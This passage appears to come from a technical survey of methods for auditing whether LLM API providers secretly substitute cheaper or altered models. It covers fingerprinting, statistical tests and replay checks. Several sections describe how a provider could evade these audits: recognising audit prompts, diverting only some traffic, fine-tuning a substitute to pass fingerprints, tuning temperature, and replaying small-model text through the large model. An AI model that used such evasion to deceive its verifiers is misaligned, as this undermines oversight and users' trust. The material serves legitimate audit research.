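The evidence then favours the cheaper model by 5 to 1. With answers in the same proportions, the ratio rises to 25 to 1 after 20 answers and about 635 to 1 after 40. Real samples would differ from these proportions, so the evidence would grow unevenly.

Bruckner applied this idea to 165 models. He used ten questions (random numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, a coin flip, and some favourites) in four languages. He asked most models each of the 40 combinations 30 times at a temperature of 1, and expensive models 15 times. The survey cost \$34.44. The auditor needs only the model's text output and a trusted deployment of the claimed model for comparison.

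He measures the difference between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For answer distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{A(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{A(y)}.$$

Scores range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The two colour distributions score about 0.05. The auditor averages the scores over all questions and accepts the endpoint if the average is below a threshold.

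With all 40 combinations, the method had an *equal error rate* of 7.3%. This means that with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. The rate was 23.3% with one combination, 10.6% with eight and 9.5% with sixteen. Sixteen combinations take 240 one-word answers, which cost a few cents at most.

An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing anyone. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints were cheating, the test would flag about 93 of them along with 66 honest ones. The rate is also optimistic, because the genuine comparisons were between two halves of the same batch of answers. In those conditions, a genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair 97.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% when the reference came from a different company hosting the same model. These numbers come from Bruckner alone, though he has published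 his data so others can check them.

Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, was 0.141 away from an open Qwen model, about the usual distance between two batches from a single deployment. That suggests a close relationship, but Bruckner presents it as a statistical observation and doesn't claim to know why the endpoint answers that way.

### Random strings and the share of diverted requests

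Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for longer random answers, such as eight digits or sixteen coin flips. Their method, IRIS, describes each answer by up to 179 features, including how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow each other and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on answers from known models then estimates how likely each model is to be the source.

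Among 17 commercial and open models, IRIS identified the right one 68% of the time from a single string of digits and 98% of the time from 32 strings. Among 45 models, its accuracy was 85% with eight strings and 96% with 48. Longer strings didn't reliably improve accuracy. The symbols within a string depend on each other, while separate requests give independent evidence.

IRIS also estimates how many requests go to a substitute. It defines a *tell* as a string so unusual for the claimed model that the genuine endpoint rarely produces one. If the genuine model produces tells at a rate $\alpha$, the substitute at a rate $q$, and the suspect endpoint at a rate $f$, then the share of requests diverted is approximately

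$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}.$$

If the genuine model produced tells in 5% of its answers and the substitute in 65%, an endpoint that produced them in 23% would be diverting $(0.23 - 0.05)/(0.65 - 0.05) = 0.18/0.60$, or 30%, of its requests to the substitute.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing real answers from pairs of models, so they knew the true share. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. Its estimates of the share were off by about four percentage points. The researchers excluded 54 of the 272 pairs from these figures because the substitute produced too few extra tells. KBF can also detect partial substitution. In its developers' simulations, it caught 95% of cases once the share reached 15% to 55%, depending on the pair, a higher threshold than the 5–10% reported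 for it earlier.

IRIS calculates in advance how many queries an audit needs, but its estimates were too low. When the researchers aimed to detect 90% of cases in which 30% of requests were diverted, only 17.8% of the usable pairs reached that target, and average detection was 73%. They attribute the shortfall to having estimated the rates from only about 33 answers per pair.

IRIS is more sensitive to quantization than the other methods. It flagged every string of 16 coin flips from a 4-bit copy of a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model as atypical of the 16-bit original. With a much smaller Qwen3, it flagged only 35% of the 4-bit copy's strings. This sensitivity makes IRIS risky for judging identity, because it could also tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers hosting the same model.

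| Method | What the auditor compares against | One audit | Models in the main test | Errors in the developers' tests | Errors in Fang and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | A database of fingerprints | 8 questions | 42 | Under 5% named wrongly | 19 of 30 genuine flagged, 14 of 60 substitutes missed |
| KBF | The official endpoint | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 16 | 0 of 16 genuine flagged, 0 of 155 substitutes missed | 0 of 30 flagged, 0 of 60 missed |
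| One-word answers | A trusted deployment | 240 answers | 165 | 9.5% of each kind | Not included |
| IRIS | A trusted endpoint and known candidates | 80 strings | 17 | 1.7% false alarms, 15% missed (30% diverted, 218 pairs) | 6 of 30 flagged, 12 of 60 missed |

All the methods in the table need only text. For the last column, Fang and colleagues ran five models under six configurations with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. The comparison favours KBF because its developers designed the test, and because IRIS works best at a temperature near 1 while the test used 0 to 0.7. Still, it shows that the error rates in the fifth column are unreliable once a relay adds an ordinary system prompt.

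### Where fingerprints fail

A method that picks the nearest model in a library will pick one even if the right model isn't there. To detect unknown models, IRIS checks whether any known model fits well, but with 45 models in the library, it rejected only 11% of unknown models at a setting that accepted 95% of known ones. Verification avoids this problem because the auditor needs only the claimed model's fingerprint. When Zhang and colleagues removed the substitute from the library, IRIS still detected 78% of mixtures. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that an endpoint isn't serving the claimed model, even without identifying the model it is serving.

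How much a fingerprint can verify depends on the reference it is compared with. Auditors can run their own copy of an open model, but their only reference for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's endpoint. They can use a fingerprint to show that a relay's answers differ from that endpoint's, but not that the endpoint serves the model OpenAI evaluated and advertised.

Stored answers also go out of date when providers update their models. In KBF's tests, all 16 models still matched after seven weeks. After nine weeks, the largest Qwen model's disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. A retest of 11 endpoints after six months found that GLM-5's disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An honest relay would have failed an audit based on the old answers.

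Closely related models take far more evidence to tell apart. If a quantized copy of the invented model said "blue" with probability 0.69 and "red" with 0.11, an auditor would need about 5,400 typical answers to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with 19 for the cheaper model. Many of the pairs that IRIS set aside were related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. KBF has trouble only when a more expensive model replaces a cheaper one. It missed 13 of 85 such cases, ten of them involving GPT-4.1-nano, because a stronger model has most of the knowledge that a weaker one has. Heavy retraining can hide a relationship altogether. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

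Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are hard to identify with one-word tests. A model that reasons before naming a colour doesn't draw the word directly from its probabilities, so Bruckner excluded every model whose reasoning he couldn't switch off. That leaves out some flagships, the models a seller gains most by replacing. IRIS flagged a model as substituted 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed. KBF is less affected because a model usually recalls the same fact whether or not it reasons first. KBF passed tests on current flagships and inside coding agents such as Claude Code.

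Good results on the models used for development can also mislead. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how many tokens an endpoint counts in a prompt. The fingerprint was perfect during development. On held-out data, it gave a result for only half of the pairs and recognized half of the true matches among those. The paper recommends fixing all thresholds before looking at the final test data.

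The most serious weakness is that a provider may recognize the audit. It can then send familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. LLMmap's eight questions are public, so a provider could recognize them. Requests for random bits are also easy to spot. A simple filter built by Zhang and colleagues caught all 13 plainly worded requests and three of four disguised ones. A second filter, which checked only the answers, missed bits hidden in an invented device log, and the fingerprint survived. Bruckner argues that auditors can keep rewording everyday questions, but he left testing this to future work.

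KBF's questions are harder for a provider to recognize because each auditor can generate private ones. A list of ten obscure boiling points still doesn't look like normal traffic, so Fang and colleagues also tried sending naturally worded questions one at a time, and caught all ten substitutions in that trial. They don't claim security against a provider that recognizes every question. They also cite GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a cheaper model until its answers pass fingerprint checks, so the provider doesn't need to recognize the audit.

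## Can statistical tests catch a provider that is trying not to be caught?

Statistical tests use ordinary prompts, so they avoid the special questions that may reveal a fingerprinting audit to the provider. They compare a batch of the endpoint's answers with what the claimed model would write, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance where two models differ.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

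Cai and colleagues treat the audit as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is the honest case, in which the endpoint's answers have the same distribution as the claimed model's for every prompt ($P_{actual} = P_{spec}$). The alternative, $H_1$, is that the distributions differ for at least one prompt. The auditor uses the answers to compute a test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects $H_0$ and flags the endpoint.

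The *false positive rate* is the chance of flagging an honest endpoint, and *power* is the chance of flagging a dishonest one. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Auditors usually set the false positive rate at 5% and then look for the test with the most power. Flagging 5% of endpoints at random would also give a power of 5%, so a test with power near 5% is useless.

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single audit but not for continuous monitoring. An auditor who tested an honest provider's endpoint every week for a year, collecting fresh answers each time, would have a $1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$ chance of at least one false alarm.

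### Maximum mean discrepancy

The model equality test that Gao and colleagues used on hosted Llama models measures the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two sets of answers. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should resemble those in the other set as much as those in its own.

The test needs a measure of resemblance, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token:

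$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

If each word is one token, "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" score 3. Writing $P$ for the claimed model's distribution and $Q$ for the endpoint's, the squared MMD is the average score within $P$, plus the average score within $Q$, minus twice the average score across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

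Suppose the answers are one token long. The claimed model outputs "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, while a cheaper model outputs "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. Two answers from the claimed model match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and two from the cheaper model match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. One answer from each matches with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The squared MMD is therefore $0.82 + 0.58 - 2 \times 0.66 = 0.08$.

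The same number comes from squaring the differences between the probabilities: $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 + (0.1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.08$. This holds in general, because the chance of a match between two independent answers is the sum of the products of their token probabilities. The three terms therefore combine into

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_i \sum_v \big(P(y_i = v) - Q(y_i = v)\big)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens. If the two distributions are equal, the result is zero.

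An auditor has only samples, and two samples from the same model will differ by chance. A *permutation test* shows how large a chance difference can be. The auditor pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. The *p-value* is the share of these splits with a statistic at least as large as the original. If it is below 0.05, the auditor rejects $H_0$.

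For example, the reference model might answer "Canberra" all five times, while the endpoint answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" four times. There are 252 ways to split these ten answers into two groups of five. All four "Sydney" answers land in the same group in only 12 of those splits, and every other split gives a smaller statistic. The p-value is therefore $12/252 \approx 0.048$, just low enough to flag the endpoint.

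The kernel misses some differences between models. Suppose one model always reports two coin flips as the same, "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another always reports them as different. The models never give the same answer, but each position is "heads" half the time in both, so the MMD is zero and no number of samples would reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels without it need far more data. For instance, a kernel that counts only identical answers finds almost no matches in a small sample of long texts.

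In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, ten times each. The test's median power against quantized and watermarked copies was 77.4%, but power varied a lot with the model, so a pass means much more for some models than for others. The test detected 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1 8B every time but 8-bit copies only 8% of the time, and it detected even 4-bit copies of Gemma-2 9B only 12% of the time.

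### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider may notice an audit that asks the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the provider's endpoint only once. The auditor gets the repeated answers from a local copy of the claimed model instead, so the test works only for models with published weights.

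The auditor first gives each answer a score. At every position, the claimed model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the auditor looks up the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.27$, and an answer containing only the model's top choices scores 0.

The auditor then compares the endpoint's answer with 100 local answers to the same prompt. If 70 local answers have lower scores and 10 have the same score, the endpoint's answer gets a random percentile between 0.70 and 0.80. If the answer came from the claimed model, its percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute often produces tokens that the claimed model ranks low, which pushes the percentiles towards 1.

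With $n$ prompts, the auditor sorts the percentiles from lowest to highest, $u_1$ to $u_n$. If they were evenly spaced, the $k$-th would fall at $(k - 0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the real percentiles are from these positions:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The three percentiles 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give about 0.03, while 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.41.

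Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts at a time from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They varied the share of answers that came from the altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. Even a good test can't average 100%, because the range includes shares close to zero.

| What the provider serves instead | Rank test, average power | MMD, average power |
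|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| 4-bit Mistral-7B | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| 4-bit Gemma-2-9B | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| 8-bit Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 8-bit Gemma-2-9B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

The rank test did no better than random flagging on 8-bit Gemma and Mistral. It beat MMD elsewhere, partly because each test got only 100 answers from the endpoint. For MMD, that meant ten answers to each of ten prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues had used 250 answers.

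The rank test is less sensitive to trivial differences in the text. Hugging Face's hosted Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. MMD, which Zhu and colleagues ran on characters, flagged the endpoint every time. Once they restored the space, MMD flagged it 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it 19% of the time even before that fix.

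Hardware can also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on another type of graphics card, the rank test flagged them 6 to 9% of the time and MMD flagged them 8 to 14% of the time, although the target false alarm rate for both was 5%.

### Substituting only some requests

A provider that expects an audit can keep the genuine model running and send only some requests to the substitute. Let $e$ be the share it diverts. The user then receives answers from a mixture:

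$$P_{actual} = (1 - e)\,P_{spec} + e\,P_{alt}.$$

Cai and colleagues tried this with the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, using 8-bit copies as the substitutes. MMD could detect the copies when they answered every query, but at $e = 0.2$ its power fell to about 5%, no better than random flagging. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit copy answered every query. Gao and colleagues' own results for small models are less uniform. Their test detected 8-bit copies of Llama-3 8B 79% of the time.

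The mathematics explains the sharp drop. Every probability in the mixture differs from the claimed model's by only $e$ times the original difference:

$$P_{actual} - P_{spec} = e\,(P_{alt} - P_{spec}).$$

MMD squares these differences, so the squared MMD is multiplied by $e^2$. In the Canberra example, it falls from 0.08 to 0.0008 when the provider diverts 10% of requests. Chance differences between two samples of $N$ answers shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so the auditor needs about $1/e^2$ times as many answers to distinguish the real difference from chance. The rank test has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts it needs grows in inverse proportion to a squared distance.

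| Share diverted | Answers needed, if 250 suffice for full substitution |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6,250 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 5% | 100,000 |

Auditors can usually afford to collect more answers. A 250-answer Wikipedia audit of the most expensive endpoint in Gao and colleagues' study cost \$0.14, so 25,000 answers would have cost about \$14. But with the same 25 prompts, the auditor would have to send each one 1,000 times, which a provider would easily notice.

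Averages are an inefficient way to look for a minority of odd answers. If the provider diverts a tenth of requests to another model ($e = 0.1$), the chance that 44 requests all reach the genuine model is $0.9^{44} \approx 1\%$, so the auditor has a 99% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer. It is hard to tell which answers were substituted, but if every one were recognizable, 44 requests would be enough to catch, with 99% probability, a provider that MMD might miss after thousands.

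### Recognizing the test and withholding information

The provider can also choose which requests to divert. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, model this by letting the diverted share depend on the prompt, replacing $e$ with $e(x)$. If the provider recognizes every audit prompt and sends it to the genuine model, then $e(x) = 0$ for those prompts. The answers then have the claimed distribution, so no test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate, however many answers the auditor collects.

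Recognizing only some of the audit prompts also helps the provider. If it diverts half of its ordinary traffic but recognizes 90% of the audit prompts, it diverts only half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of the audit. By the $1/e^2$ rule, the auditor then needs 100 times as many answers as it would if the provider recognized none of the prompts.

Single, natural prompts are the best defence, but a provider could still recognise them. WildChat is public, so a provider could compare incoming requests with it. Auditors can avoid this by using prompts from their own work. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works and sends the substitute only the prompts on which its answers would look typical.

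A provider can make auditing even harder by withholding information. Chauvin (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reports that the log probabilities of one output token can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A provider can prevent such checks by returning only text. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers restricted one API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. The providers may have done this to protect trade secrets, but it also took a tool away from auditors.

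A provider that hides its sampling settings can also blame a lower-than-expected benchmark score on a higher temperature. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature can't refute this.

### Counting anomalous answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) presents a method, also called API-TAIL, that looks for individual answers the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor sends each prompt once and runs a local copy of the claimed model over the returned text, so the method needs published weights but no log probabilities from the provider.

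For each token in an answer, the local model gives a *surprisal* $s_t$, which is the token's log probability with the sign reversed. It also gives the average surprisal $H_t$ that its own choices would have at that position, and their variance $\sigma_t^2$. The answer's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

or the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than the claimed model's typical answer.

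Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, and at each position the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The claimed model would choose the less likely token 2.5 times on average. An answer with the less likely token in eight positions has a score of about 3.7. The claimed model would choose the less likely token eight or more times in only about one of every 440 answers.

API-TAIL adjusts for temperature before counting high scores. An honest provider that uses a higher temperature than the auditor expects will produce answers that are slightly more surprising across the whole batch, while a provider that diverts 10% of requests produces a few very surprising answers among ordinary ones. API-TAIL therefore computes the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes most of the general shift and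 leaves the outliers. API-TAIL then counts the answers with $z > 3$ and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They built dishonest endpoints by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers from their own copies of the claimed models. With 200 requests and 10% diverted, API-TAIL had the following power:

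| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

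An API-TAIL audit costs less than \$0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics card. The researchers also adapted MMD and the rank test to tolerate the same honest variations as API-TAIL, and both had zero power on the short answers. The adapted MMD was given only two answers per prompt, but it still had zero power in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt and up to 25% of requests diverted. Developers of a competing method made these versions of the tests, though the $1/e^2$ rule would also predict poor results.

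API-TAIL often misses a substitute that writes much like the claimed model. For short Qwen answers, it flags an endpoint when at least eight answers are outliers. If 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute, about eight of those 20 must be outliers, or slightly fewer if some genuine answers are outliers too. Doubling the number of requests raised the power against the previous Qwen release from 33% to 62%. More requests didn't help with long answers from the developer's own platform, where the power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to the substitute.

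### Many ways to be honest

Honest providers run the same model differently. They choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, add a default system prompt or penalize repeated words, often without telling anyone. A test that compares an endpoint with a single reference configuration may flag any of these choices. Mei and colleagues therefore replace the single null hypothesis with a *composite* one, which allows a whole set $C$ of legitimate configurations:

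$$H_0:\; P_{actual} = P_{spec}^{(c)} \quad \text{for some } c \in C.$$

For each of 16 to 19 configurations, the researchers simulate many honest audits with a local model and find the number of outliers that only 5% of the audits exceed. They use the highest of these numbers as the threshold. At 26 real endpoints that they considered honest, API-TAIL's highest false alarm rate was 6.9%.

The test can wrongly flag an honest provider if its set of configurations omits a kind of setting the provider uses. Qwen's developer appears to penalize words that the answer already contains. When the researchers removed such penalties from the set, API-TAIL flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. With the penalties included, it flagged no honest Qwen endpoint in more than 3.5% of those audits. But a wider set can also make it easier for a dishonest provider to pass, because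 each new configuration can raise the threshold but never lower it.

Choosing the configurations is partly a judgement about what counts as honest. Mei and colleagues' set includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies, so a provider that secretly quantizes a model may well pass. The three Qwen endpoints that openly used a 4-bit format almost never triggered an alarm. But API-TAIL did flag an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. A customer who cares about precision but not about the system prompt would want the 4-bit endpoints to be flagged and the other endpoint to pass.

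*AgentProv* (2026) also finds that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest providers. It proposes comparing which tools a model chooses in a set of situations, again with an MMD test, and reports that this test rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tried.

Neither API-TAIL nor the rank test can check a closed model such as Claude, because the auditor has no weights to run. Miao and colleagues' method can, because it needs only text from the provider's official endpoint. Like Bruckner's one-word test, it compares how often each answer to a simple question appears. It asks five questions 50 times each, and an audit costs between \$0.003 and \$0.048. For some models, however, even minor configuration changes led to a failed audit.

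### What a passed test means

A passed test means the auditor detected no difference on the prompts used, at the time of the test, with the number of answers collected. This result is more reassuring when the test has high power to detect the substitution the auditor fears.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an endpoint sold as Qwen3.8-27B diverts 10% of requests to the previous release. With 200 short answers, API-TAIL would miss this 67% of the time, while an honest endpoint would pass at least 96.5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the endpoint is cheating is still

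$$\frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.965} \approx 41\%.$$

If the auditor is worried about substitution by Qwen3.8-Flash and collects long answers, the same calculation gives about 1%. Both figures assume that the provider didn't recognize the audit. If it did, a pass would be no evidence against substitution.

An audit report should therefore state the prompts, dates and settings, and the smallest share of diverted requests that the test would probably have caught. Others can check a claim such as "We would have detected 10% substitution by Qwen3.8-Flash with 99% probability", but not a badge that says only "verified".

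Miao and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from a genuine one with a hidden prompt, a search tool or some other change to the service, so a failed test doesn't prove that the provider substituted the model.

In a later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". API-TAIL's results show that this claim is too sweeping for open models when the provider can't recognize the audit. It still holds when the provider can recognize the audit or substitutes a close relative of the claimed model.

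Even a powerful test doesn't authenticate any particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that MMD and the rank test check whether outputs fit the claimed model's distribution, without reproducing a specific run. If a provider diverts 1% of requests, a user who sends 500 can expect about five substituted answers, and a passed audit won't identify them.

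## Can an answer be checked by running the model again?

Someone who holds the claimed model's weights can check a particular answer by running the model again. The verifier also needs the sampling settings and full prompt that the original server used, including any hidden system prompt. If the settings call for random choices, the verifier must also have the *seed*, a number that determines the software's random draws.

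Checking an answer is faster than writing it. A model that writes 300 tokens has to run 300 times, because each token depends on the ones before it, and every run reads the weights from memory. The verifier already has all 300 tokens, so it can feed them in together and get the model's probabilities at every position in a single pass. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the typical gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times.

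### Why a second run can give a different answer

Two runs of a model can give different text even at a temperature of zero, where the model makes no random choices. Cai and colleagues compared temperature-zero answers from several API services with answers from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

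The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, it gets 1000, and subtracting 1000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts 1000 from 1000 first and then adds 0.4, it gets 0.4. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and computes them in parallel. How it splits the sum depends on the type of GPU, the software and the size of the *batch* (the group of requests that the server computes together). A customer's answer can therefore change with the number of requests other people send at the same moment.

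In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often the batch changes a token. They ran five open models at temperature zero in batches of various sizes and compared each answer with a reference run that doesn't depend on the batch. They counted only steps up to the first difference, since the texts diverge after that. For the two Llama models, the token changed on 0.32% to 0.59% of steps, depending on the model and the set of test questions. Across all five models, the range was 0.32% to 1.27%.

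Even these low per-token rates can make a long answer likely to differ when the model is run again. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If each token carried that risk independently, only $0.9952^{300} \approx 24\%$ of 300-token answers would be identical.

Most of the changes happened where two tokens were almost tied. In the Llama models and the two ordinary Qwen models, the token from the reference run was always among the top three in the batched run. An auditor can therefore feed the provider's own tokens into the model and check at each position whether the provider's choice was reasonable, instead of generating a new answer and comparing the two texts. That way, one harmless change doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

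Much of the variation between runs comes from differences in setup, not chance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified software on rented Nvidia GPUs and got results that matched to the last bit whenever the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs were the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as whole numbers, for which the software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a similar irregularity, with four of 20 runs of the same model on the same input giving different tokens. It attributes the differences to the order of operations on the GPU but doesn't identify the routine responsible.

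A provider could make exact checks possible by disclosing its hardware and software and recording its batch sizes, which takes one whole number per pass. It could then no longer blame a discrepancy on numerical noise. It could also use software whose results don't depend on the batch. According to Cankaya, one early version of such software reduced throughput by about 20%, although DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own. Chu and colleagues reduce the overhead by recomputing only near-ties. They recomputed 15% to 19% of steps for two of their models but almost half for a third. Without the provider's cooperation, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

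### Comparing log probabilities

The simplest check that tolerates small differences uses log probabilities. The provider returns one with each token, and the verifier compares it with the value from its own run. In an invented example, the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, or a log probability of −0.105. Another type of GPU might shift this to −0.106, while an 8-bit copy might give −0.117. A tolerance of 0.005 would accept the other GPU and reject the copy. The check fails if servers running the original model differ from each other by as much as the copy differs from the original.

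Cai and colleagues examined how much results differ when the model has not been replaced. They ran the same prompts at temperature zero on two types of GPU and under several versions of two software packages, then plotted the log probabilities of the first 20 tokens. The values were unstable from the early tokens on, even in this controlled setting. The researchers expected more variation at commercial providers, which combine many customers' requests.

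The first version of their paper nevertheless called log probabilities the strongest software technique. It said they could reliably reveal even quantization or a minor version change if the auditor has a reference copy, but warned that they were not accurate enough against a determined provider. The abstract of the revised version says that nondeterminism in production has "defeated" these methods. That is fair for an outsider who compares a few tokens from an unknown server. It seems too sweeping for a verifier who knows the provider's set-up, because Cankaya found that number format and precision affect the results more than GPU type or batch size does.

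The check also depends on the provider returning log probabilities. Of the 11 API services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned none.

The verifier can check an answer without the provider's figures by averaging its own log probabilities for the returned tokens. *DiFR* shows how a provider can cheat this check. Llama 3.1 8B tends to assign slightly lower probabilities to text from a 4-bit copy of itself than to its own text, so the provider lowers the copy's temperature until the average matches the original's. In the paper's test, this reduced detection almost to the level of guessing.

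### TOPLOC: a compact record of activations

The provider can give the verifier richer evidence from inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last of these lists has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes per token, too much to store for every answer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size. The method works as follows:

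1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations and notes the position $i_j$ and value $v_j$ of each.
2. It finds a polynomial $P$ that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic so that no new rounding errors arise:
$$P(i_j \bmod m) = v_j.$$
The provider hands over the polynomial's 128 coefficients and the number $m$, which shortens the positions without making any two of them equal.
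3. The verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and the answer, finds its own 128 largest activations and looks up the provider's values at those positions.
4. The computer stores each value as an exponent and a fraction, as in scientific notation. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the fractions, which run from 0 to 127, and rejects the answer if they differ by more than 10 on average or if the median difference is above 8.

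The method uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least. Values near zero often result from large numbers that almost cancel, so a small rounding error can change them completely.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model on another GPU or with other software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction added | At least 67 |
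| A different model | At least 125 |

A single record was enough to expose a different model or any of the three hidden instructions tested, including one that only told the model to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at error figures from these same experiments, so the method might make some mistakes on new hardware or models. It is also worse at detecting quantization. The 8-bit and 16-bit copies differed so little that the verifier might need the same hardware and software as the provider to tell them apart.

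The main loophole is that a dishonest provider can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text and hand over its genuine activations. The record will match because the large model did process the text, even though it didn't generate it. Log probabilities have the same weakness if the verifier checks only that the reported values are correct.

This trick can save a provider money, although *DiFR* argues that the gain is small because the provider must run the genuine model anyway. Reading a text costs less than writing it, which is also why replay is affordable. If reading with the large model costs a fifth as much as writing with it, and writing with the small model costs a tenth as much, the fraud costs 30% of honest service. The provider still needs enough memory to keep the large model loaded.

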